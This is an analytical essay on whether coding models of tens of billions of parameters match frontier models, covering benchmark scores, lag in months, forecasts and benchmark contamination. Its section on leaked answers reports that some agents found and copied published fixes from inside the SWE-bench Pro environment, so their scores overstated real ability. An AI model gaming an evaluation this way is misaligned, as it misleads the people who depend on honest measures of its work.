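# Can a model of tens of billions of parameters match frontier coding performance?

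## What would count as matching the frontier at coding?

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A "27B" model has 27 billion of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few of its many parallel blocks of weights for each token, and the parameters it uses for a given token are called the active parameters.

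A model of 20 to 40 billion parameters can run on a single graphics card. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, are thought to be far larger. The companies behind them rarely publish parameter counts, but *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, puts them at hundreds of billions or even trillions. Small models have long trailed frontier models at programming, but several writers on AI now forecast that they will catch up. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what counts as catching up and on what is counted in "tens of billions".

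### Coding agents and how benchmarks score them

Much of the programming people now give to language models is done by coding agents. A coding agent is a model running in a loop, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and receives the results until it stops or runs out of time. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions and tools and decides what text goes to the model at each step. That text has to fit in the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Alibaba's Qwen team gives a context window of 262,144 tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model. At ten tokens per line, that is about 26,000 lines of code, which is a lot for one bug but only a small part of a large company's codebase.

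Any coding score therefore measures a model and a harness together. For this reason, *SWE-AGI* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from a written specification, uses "model" for the language model alone and "agent" for the model plus its front-end, tools and policies. The choice of harness can also affect token use. When Raschka tried models on a local machine in several harnesses for *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Claude Code seemed to use about twice as many tokens as Codex.

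Coding agents are usually tested on repository benchmarks, which are sets of real problems from software projects. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using the same harness for all of them. For each problem, the agent started with a snapshot of the repository and the text of the issue, and it could run shell commands, change files and run tests for at most 250 steps and two hours. A problem counted as resolved only if the final code passed every one of a fixed set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a part of the program behaves correctly. A run that hit the time limit counted as a failure.

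This scoring is strict, because a fix that fails one test out of fifty gets no credit, and narrow, because a clumsy fix that passes them all gets as much credit as an elegant one. Two similar but harder benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE 1.1, matter more for comparison with today's frontier models.

### Three meanings of "match"

The most demanding meaning of matching the frontier is same-day parity, where a small model solves as many tasks as the best model available at that moment. A weaker one is delayed parity, where the small model equals what the frontier could do some months earlier. The third is parity on fixed tasks, where the small model does a chosen set of tasks as well as a frontier model does, regardless of how it performs on others.

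Qwen3.8-27B has delayed parity on SWE-bench Pro but not same-day parity. Qwen released it on 14 August 2026 and reported a score of 61.7, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same table. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the delay is about six months. Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model that was already on the market, scored 80.0 in the results Qwen reported for its own much larger model, released the same week.

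The evidence for even this delayed parity is mixed. Qwen3.8-27B still trails Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, by 73.0 to 78.2. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen used the officially reported score for Opus 4.6 but ran the other models itself, in the Claude Code harness and on a version of the benchmark with faulty tasks corrected. Some of Qwen3.8-27B's eight-point lead on that benchmark may come from these differences.

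*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of a model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored S or more. When the frontier moves quickly, a model can lag by only a few months and still score well below the best model. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a blend of many benchmarks, and lagged GPT-5.4 by only 3.4 months, but Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

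Parity on fixed tasks is the easiest of the three to reach, and how much it means depends on who chose the tasks. *SvelteBench Visualization* (khromov) reports results on SvelteBench, a set of small exercises in a web programming framework. It lists 39 models with a perfect average score, including the 31B model Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later and stronger model, scores 98.9%. A tie like this is mostly a sign that the exercises have become too easy to separate the models. But for a developer whose work consists of such exercises, the tied models do perform equally well, and the cheaper one is the sensible choice.

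Harder benchmarks can also produce ties. *GVS5H* (slee-persis) reports that five Qwen3.8-27B models match Claude Fable 5 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming puzzles. This compares five models with one, and the puzzles are self-contained, so an agent does not have to find its way around an existing repository.

Even within a single benchmark, a small model can look close to a large one or far behind it, depending on the tasks chosen. SWE-bench Verified includes human estimates of how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Zhou and colleagues used these estimates to compare two models from one family, GLM-4.7-Flash with 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.7 with 355 billion. On tasks estimated to take under fifteen minutes, the small model resolved 62% and the large one 77%. On tasks estimated to take more than an hour, the figures were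 2% and 36%. There were only 45 of these long tasks and each model tried them once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the small model clearly fell further behind on them.

### Tens of billions of what?

A model's total and active parameter counts can differ enormously. Alongside its 27B model, Qwen released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, an MoE model with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. It has "tens of billions" of parameters if only the active ones count, but running it on one graphics card is impractical. All its blocks have to be in memory, or quickly accessible, because any of them may be needed for the next token. At 4 bits per weight, the file alone would be about 1,200 GB.

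Total and active parameter counts can rank two models differently by size. Alibaba Cloud advertised an earlier 27B model, Qwen3.6-27B, as beating models with up to fifteen times its total parameter count. The comparison was with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.2 against 76.2. But it is a dense model, so it uses all 27 billion weights for every token, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion. Qwen3.6-27B therefore needs far less memory but more arithmetic per token.

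A model's file size depends on the number of bytes used to store each weight as well as the number of weights. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so 27 billion of them should take about 54 GB. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives 55.6 GB for the published files, against 807 GB for the 397B model. Willison then ran a compressed copy of 16.8 GB on a home machine. The copy's format is called 4-bit, but it averages about five bits per weight because such formats keep some weights at higher precision. A card with 24 GB of memory can hold the compressed copy but not the original.

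A heavily compressed large model can take up as little memory as a much smaller one. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, as an 80.8 GB file, or a little over two bits per weight. It fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The index score quoted beside it comes from the full-precision version on a server, so it doesn't describe exactly the model that runs on the laptop.

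Quanta Magazine noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as a "small" model, and that the new small models topped out at around 10 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 40 billion total parameters. They call this a practical cutoff for what is likely to fit on one high-end GPU, and do not claim that ability changes at that size. For the question of matching the frontier, it is best to define a small model as one with about 20 to 40 billion total parameters. Total parameters are the most stable of the three measures because they stay the same however the weights are stored.

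### The forecast as an argument

Forecasters who expect small models to catch up predict different kinds of parity. Engineered Intelligence's *When Can You Run Claude Code Overnight, On Your Own Hardware?*, written in February 2026, predicts delayed parity, with a 32B model on a $2,200 desktop coding at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5 by February 2027. Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* also predicts delayed parity, with laptop-sized models reaching the level of Claude Fable 5 and real-world parity coming perhaps 6 to 12 months after benchmark parity. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista would bet on open models being on a par for most everyday tasks within two years, which is parity on fixed tasks. None of the three predicts same-day parity, and their forecasts imply it only if the lag keeps shrinking to zero.

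The reasoning behind the forecasts is better than a line drawn through past scores. Put as an argument, it starts from the premise that small models fall behind for reasons one can name. They store fewer facts. On one card, memory runs short once the context grows long, and so does speed. The next premise is that a technique exists for each of these limits:

- context management, which means choosing what goes into the context window, so that an agent can look up what the model does not know;
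- mixture of experts, which lets a model hold many weights and use few of them per token;
- multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the data a model keeps about earlier tokens (the KV cache);
- speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass;
- low-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

The last premise is that these limits separate small models from large ones. If the premises all hold, small models will match large ones as the techniques mature. Engineered Intelligence adds that the gains multiply, because compression puts a better model on the same machine, faster inference makes it usable, and a good harness lowers the ability the model needs.

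Some evidence supports the forecast. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, notes that GPT-3, probably a 175B model, scored about 44% on a well-known test of general knowledge, and that a 3B model later scored about 65%. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that fits in 128 GB and finds that its index score rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months while the machines' memory stayed the same. In June 2025 BigDATAwire reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as an ideal "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable.

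The argument is weakest at its last premise. Goedecke, who would like small models to succeed, doubts that reasoning can be separated so neatly from knowledge. A model may need a great many concrete examples in its weights to reason well, and many parameters to form broad abstractions. If so, looking up facts would help only with the facts. A second difficulty, which Goedecke touches on in remarking that larger models may always be smarter, is that makers of large models can use every technique on the list too. Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model, for example, is a mixture of experts. A technique that helps small and large models equally can let small models reach a given level of ability sooner without bringing them any closer to the best large models of the time.

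The kind of limit a technique removes also matters. Halving the memory a model needs does not directly help it solve more tasks, but it might do so indirectly, for instance by making room for a larger model or for more steps before a time limit runs out. The table lists what each technique acts on directly and how it could increase the number of tasks solved. The last column contains hypotheses, and the forecast depends on a good number of them being true.

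| Technique | Acts directly on | How it could lead to more solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Context management | What the agent can solve | The relevant code is in the window and the clutter is out of it |
| Mixture of experts | Speed: fewer weights in use per token | More total weights at a speed people will accept |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory: a smaller KV cache | Longer contexts on the same card |
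| Speculative decoding | Speed: several tokens per pass of the main model | More steps or more attempts in the same time |
| Low-bit quantisation | Memory, and some speed | A larger model on the same card |

Training and repeated attempts are missing from the list, and both can raise a score without adding parameters. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* credits better data and better reinforcement learning alongside mixture of experts and quantisation. Zhou and colleagues suspect the same causes are behind the rise of small models on SWE-bench, though their study could not isolate them. Repeated attempts matter because a benchmark can report pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single try, or pass@n, the share solved by at least one of n tries, and pass@n is never lower than pass@1. A small model with five tries may well score the same as a frontier model with one, but whether that counts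 as a match depends on whether anyone can tell which of the five answers is right.

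## How close are models of this size, and how many months behind?

On three coding benchmarks, the best small models of late 2026 solve about two-thirds to four-fifths as many tasks as the best frontier models in the table below. On an independent index of general ability, they get less than a third of the leader's score.

Most of the coding scores come from companies that make the models. Qwen published the figures for Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B on one model card. It published scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the card for its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, hosted as Qwen3.8-Max. The DeepSWE score for Inkling 2 Mini comes from Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2's 74.3 comes from the system card that Anthropic published with the model on 9 November, as recorded by LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The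 scores in the last column come from an independent tester. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives those for the small models, and O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) gives the one for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Total parameters | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 |
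|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 61.7 | 73.0 | 42.2 | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4B (3.4B active) | – | – | 48.2 | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 30B | 51.2 | 51.7 | – | – |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | – | – | – | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not published | 80.0 | 84.6 | 70.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | 64.6 | 88.8 | 73.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not published | – | – | 74.3 | 65 |

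### How the gap changes with the test

On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen ran all four models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. OpenAI has its own harness, Codex, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 64.6 may understate its ability. Taken at face value, the scores put Qwen3.8-27B three points behind one frontier model and eighteen behind another.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen ran its 27B model in a harness called Terminus and compared it with the best published scores for the frontier models. Fable 5's score came from an Artificial Analysis run in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol's came from OpenAI's own run in Codex. The comparison with Fable 5, a gap of 11.6 points, is fairer because the harnesses are more alike.

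The gap is widest on DeepSWE 1.1, where Qwen3.8-27B solved 42.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.0%. The company Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 long tasks from scratch, across 91 active repositories in five languages. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, notes that the tasks were never added to the public repositories, which makes it less likely that a model saw them in training. Agents work without internet access, and a hand-written program checks what the finished code does without requiring a particular implementation. Qwen tried two harnesses for the frontier models and kept the better score, but used only Claude Code for its small model, which may explain a little of the gap.

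Some of these differences are within the noise. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) reproduces Datacurve's leaderboard from 20 June, on which Fable 5 scores 70% ± 4 points and GPT-5.5 scores 67% ± 6 points. Inkling 2 Mini's six-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B amounts to about seven tasks, and Thinking Machines warns that the test setups behind its chart vary by model, so the two are best treated as level. The gap of 25 to 30 points to the frontier is much larger than these margins.

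Two more coding benchmarks appear on both of Qwen's cards, and Qwen's 27B model comes much closer to frontier models on one than on the other. On NL2Repo-Bench, which asks an agent to write a whole repository from a description, Qwen reports 42.3 for the 27B model and 69.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that ranks below Fable 5 on most of the card's coding tests. On QwenSWEBench, which Qwen built for its own use, the 27B model scores 79.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol (73.5) and below Fable 5 (86.3).

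Other small models are designed for this kind of work. Cohere trained North Mini Code, which Raschka describes, for terminal work and repository tasks in several harnesses. It has 30 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active.

The Artificial Analysis index avoids much of this trouble because one organisation tests all the models. But it covers much more than coding, and the small models look much weaker on it. Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B all score 20. Far larger open-weight models don't reach the top either. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 for a model with 594 billion total parameters and 17 billion active, about 22 times the total size of Inkling 2 Mini. Fable 5.2 leads the index, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports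 that the same two models also lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

A lower score would matter less if small models were always much cheaper and faster, but the index results are mixed. Artificial Analysis measured an average of $3.53 and 38.2 minutes per task for Qwen3.8-27B, which writes about 110,000 tokens per task. O'Shei gives $26.54 and 45 minutes for Fable 5.2. Inkling 2 Mini is far cheaper and faster, at $0.59 and 9.0 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a proprietary model, scores 28 at $0.15 per task, which is a higher score than any of the three small models and a lower price than the two with cost figures. These prices are for hosted models, so they don't apply to someone who runs a small model on a card they already own.

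Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Qubrid, a cloud vendor, reported in its review of Qwen3.8-27B that the model scored 52 on the version then in use. The same weights score 20 on the November version because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests. Comparing the old 52 with Fable 5.2's new 65 would wrongly suggest that a 27B model had nearly caught up.

### From points to months

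Points on one benchmark don't convert into points on another, so analysts often measure the gap in time instead. If the record scores of frontier models and of small models are plotted as two lines against date, the vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points and the horizontal distance is the lag.

Alibaba's updated Qwen3-30B-A3B was six months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released on 29 July 2025, according to data Epoch AI published that August. It scored 53 on the version of the index then in use. The first frontier model in Epoch's data to reach that level was OpenAI's o3-mini, which was released on 30 January 2025 and scored 55. The best frontier model on 29 July, Grok 4, scored 68, which was 15 points higher than the Qwen model.

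A single pair of models can mislead, so Epoch fitted a straight line through the record scores of each group and averaged the horizontal distance between the lines. Its small group held the best open-weight models that could fit on NVIDIA's top gaming card at 4 bits per weight. That meant up to 28 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion on its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090. The average lag depended on the measure:

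| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | A blend of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

This is the source of Epoch's headline figure of 6 to 12 months, and it comes closest to answering the question for models of 20 to 40 billion parameters. But none of the four measures specifically tests coding, and Epoch expects the lag in real use to be somewhat longer, since developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

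The third weakness is the memory budget. Epoch assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens and set aside 6.6 GiB for the KV cache, which stores data about earlier tokens. Coding agents often go well past 20,000 tokens, and Epoch estimates that the cache would take 15 GiB at that length. On an RTX 5090, that leaves about 13 GiB for the weights after software overhead, enough for roughly 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Models with a more compact cache lose less, but Epoch's size limit for its small group was probably somewhat too high for long coding sessions.

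For open-weight models of any size, the lag is shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured an average lag of 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. This rule gives somewhat shorter lags than yaroslavvb's, which allows no shortfall in score.

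Epoch AI has repeated the exercise, and *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) puts the lag at four months for the period since January, slightly longer than before. Narrower tests give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, reports lags of about 7 months on a furniture-assembly benchmark in September 2026 and 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October.

Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by more on benchmarks whose questions are kept private. One method divides each benchmark into steps of about five points and measures the time between the first proprietary model and the first open-weight model to cross each step. Across 17 benchmarks, this gives a lag in 2026 of roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Developers probably tune their models to public tests, on purpose or not. Some of the extra lag on private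 tests may be measurement error, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, which sometimes run them incorrectly.

By the same method, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it has grown since. yaroslavvb finds nearly the reverse on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That analysis applies one recent version of the index to every model back to 2023, and yaroslavvb warns that the old models' low scores are noisy. Both results can be right for their own benchmarks, so whether open-weight models seem to be catching up or falling behind depends heavily on the benchmarks chosen.

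Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles. A frontier lab finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then other labs work out what it did and copy it, partly by training on its models' outputs. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the first proprietary model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current agent era, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

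But frontier releases also sped up. By their count, the leading labs released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. An 8.5-month lag therefore spanned about two frontier releases, while a 4.8-month lag spans nearly three and a 6-month lag more than three. Open-weight models now catch up to a given frontier model sooner, but the leading labs have released more new models by then.

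The best available evidence of how far small models lag on coding is still the comparison between Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.6, which is six months older. Qwen3.8-27B leads on SWE-bench Pro and trails on Terminal-Bench 2.1. By Qwen's figures, it also leads on QwenSWEBench and trails on NL2Repo-Bench, 42.3 to 47.6. If the scores hold, its lag is under six months on the two benchmarks where it leads and more than six months on the other two. Together with Epoch's older figures, this suggests that small models are very roughly six months to a year behind on public coding benchmarks. The lag is probably longer on private ones.

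### Forecasts that extend a line

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* extrapolates its curve for 128 GB laptops from a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2026 to roughly 75 by May 2027, using a doubling time of 10.7 months.

At the stated rate, the index would rise from 47 to 47 × 2^(12/10.7), or about 102, in twelve months, not 75. Reaching 75 would require a doubling time of about 18 months. The index combines benchmarks scored out of 100, so it cannot keep doubling at a steady rate anyway.

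The curve also rests on only five points: 10, 16, 14, 33 and 47. The dip to 14 is odd, because the author's rule was to pick the best model released by each date, and the model that scored 16 was still available. Most of the rise came in two jumps, the first from a large mixture-of-experts model in August 2025 and the second from a pair of releases in April 2026. A curve fitted to the last two points alone would double about every 14 months. Because the curve tracks only laptop models, even a correct forecast would not show how far ahead the frontier will be.

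The author warned that Artificial Analysis might well change the index, and it has. Nobody can now check a score of 75 on the old version against current results. On the November version, even Fable 5.2 scores only 65.

The date of a second forecast has also passed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it had shrunk steadily since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on about 3 December 2026, but the best open-weight models are still months behind. In mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are proprietary, held the top two places on the index.

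Dborin did not expect anything else. The prediction was partly a joke about how easy it is to draw such a line, and most of the article argues against it. Dborin repeated the analysis on all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis supplied data, and the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months over the whole period. On one of the 18, the coding index, the lag fell from 15 months to a month or two. This is the strongest evidence for convergence in coding from any of these analyses, but it covers open-weight models of every size, and those that set the records can have many times more than 40 billion parameters.

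The gain in small models' coding scores from April to August 2026 was a poor guide to the next three months. On DeepSWE 1.1, Qwen3.6-27B, released on 22 April, scored 13.3, and Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August, scored 42.2. A straight line through those two results reaches about 67 on 20 November and GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.0 on about 13 December. On 20 November, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini and reported that it scored 48.2 and led every open-weight model under 100 billion parameters on the benchmark.

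Forecasts that small models would match frontier models after a delay have been more accurate. Engineered Intelligence predicted that small models would reach the level of Claude Opus 4.5 by February 2027. Six months before that date, Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.5's successor on SWE-bench Pro, but not on Terminal-Bench. Such forecasts are safer because they only require the lag to stay under some limit.

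### Why a steady lag does not close the gap

If small models always trail the frontier by L months, and F(t) is the frontier's best score at time t, then the small models' best score is F(t − L) and the gap is F(t) − F(t − L). The gap stays above zero as long as the frontier keeps improving. If the frontier gains two points a month and the lag is six months, small models are 12 points behind. If the frontier speeds up to four points a month, the gap grows to 24 points with the same lag.

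In Epoch's 2025 data, the best small model with an index score in June 2024 was Gemma 2 27B, at 20, while the best frontier model, GPT-4o, scored 30. In August 2025, on the same version of the index, the best small model scored 53 and GPT-5 scored 69. The best small-model score more than doubled in 14 months, but the gap grew from 10 points to 16. The average lag was 6.3 months.

Scores can also converge because a benchmark runs out of hard questions. F(t) then flattens near the maximum, and every model reaches the same score after L months. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen reports 90.3 for its 27B model and 88.8 for Opus 4.6, which leaves little room for either to improve. Meanwhile, frontier models are being used for other work that a saturated benchmark would not measure. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its engineers used the models for software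 migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

The gap can close fully only if the lag shrinks to zero. That is difficult if catching up works as Cloutier and colleagues describe, because a lab can't copy an advance before someone else has made it. Copying can get faster, but it always takes some time. To remove the lag, the developers of small models would need to make some of the advances first, or the frontier labs would need to stall.

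Open-weight models can still catch up for a while. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their blend of agent benchmarks. They kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it and partly because they don't consider benchmarks a perfect proxy for real work. By November Anthropic had released two more versions of Fable.

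A lag can also be measured only for levels that small models have already reached, so it can't establish when they will match today's frontier. It can still be used to make a testable prediction. Fable 5 had scored 70% on DeepSWE by 20 June 2026. If small models trail by six months, one should reach about 70% by late December, or by June 2027 if they trail by a year. The best small model was at 48% in late November, so the six-month figure looks too optimistic on this benchmark.

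## Do the scores hold up in everyday coding work?

Most of the coding scores above come from public benchmarks, and a model can do better on those than in ordinary use. Its training data may have included the test problems or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Its developer may have tuned it to the kind of prompts and tools the benchmark uses. The tester may also have run the models under different conditions. All of this can raise large models' scores too, so the scores understate the gap only if small models' scores rise more.

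### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. Developers train models on public code, so the fixes for these problems can easily end up in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details of the task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some of the problems. Opus 4.5 also reproduced a code comment word for word.

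OpenAI also found faulty tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name fails. Another description covers one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

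Contamination makes such tests easier to pass, because a model that remembers the published fix knows what the description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The 59.4% comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent leaderboard, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. That is 485 of 500 problems, so Opus 5 must have solved at least 67 of the faulty ones. OpenAI may have overestimated how hard some of them were, but memory of the fixes probably explains part of the result.

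None of the models that OpenAI questioned is known to be small. A small model has less room to store individual fixes, so this kind of contamination might favour large models. But Epoch AI thinks developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement because it found less contamination there and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents working with a human researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. Most of the faults cause correct solutions to fail. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description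 calls for one space, but the hidden test expects two. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

Agents could also find the published fix from inside the test environment. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the problem and the steps the center took to block it. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions this way.

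The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.5, running in Codex, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in that index. If OpenAI's models do unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro, the three-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test makes the small model look closer to the frontier than it is. The two models are 31 points apart on DeepSWE 1.1.

### Test conditions on the Qwen3.8-27B card

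Qwen's most striking comparison gives its 27B model 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 53.4, but the scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Opus 4.6 was tested on the original, including any faulty tasks in it, while Qwen's model was tested on a version without them.

CAIS ran Opus 4.6 itself in a plain terminal harness called Terminus-2 and got 56.7, which would cut the small model's lead from 8.3 points to 5.0, or about 37 tasks. If 30% of the benchmark was broken, Qwen had about 220 tasks to correct. By this rough calculation, the rest of the lead would disappear if the corrections turned a failure into a pass for Opus 4.6 on one in six of those tasks. Opus 4.6 might gain fewer passes, or even lose some, because better tests also catch incomplete fixes that used to pass. Qwen gives no score for Opus 4.6 on the corrected version, so the actual effect is unknown.

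The choice of harness adds to the uncertainty, and it seems to matter more for lighter models. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, while the lightweight GPT-5.4-nano scored 15 points higher. Someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B in a harness other than Qwen's could get a quite different result.

Scores also vary by chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment by other researchers, who ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They estimated that detecting a real two-point difference takes about nine runs.

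The small model's largest coding lead over Opus 4.6, 79.0 to 63.8, is on QwenSWEBench, Qwen's in-house benchmark. Outsiders can't check how closely Qwen's training tasks resemble it. The previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 49.3 on it, so the new model gained almost 30 points in four months. The new model gained almost as many on DeepSWE 1.1, an outside benchmark, which suggests that the improvement is not just familiarity with Qwen's own test.

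### Benchmark prompts and ordinary requests

Tuning to a benchmark's format is harder to detect than a leaked answer. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards success. A model trained this way can come to depend on particular tool names or prompt styles. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes randomly changing the names of the tools, their parameters and the wording of the prompts in some kinds of training so that the model would not adapt to a single setup.

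Benchmark prompts also contain more information than people usually type. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The other benchmark descriptions added details such as the desired behaviour or the steps that reproduce a bug.

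The researchers then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and gave both versions to seven models. The models' average success rate was 6.4 percentage points lower on the realistic requests. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by about 8 points, but including the steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference.

The gap between the strongest and weakest models narrowed when requests were vague. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3, the worst, fell from 34.1% to 30.1%. None of the seven is known to have 20 to 40 billion parameters, so small models could behave differently.

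### Results from outside testers

Independent results for small models on repository tasks are scarce. *You don't need long context* (2026) includes runs of a compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 68.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 77.2% Alibaba Cloud advertised. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the compressed copy solved 43.8%, compared with the 63.4% Qwen reports.

Compression and a different harness probably explain part of the shortfall. On Terminal-Bench, the compressed copy reached 49.4% when the harness condensed the conversation at 24,000 tokens. But people who run the model on one graphics card usually have to use a compressed copy, often with a harness of their own choice, so the lower scores may better reflect the performance they will get.

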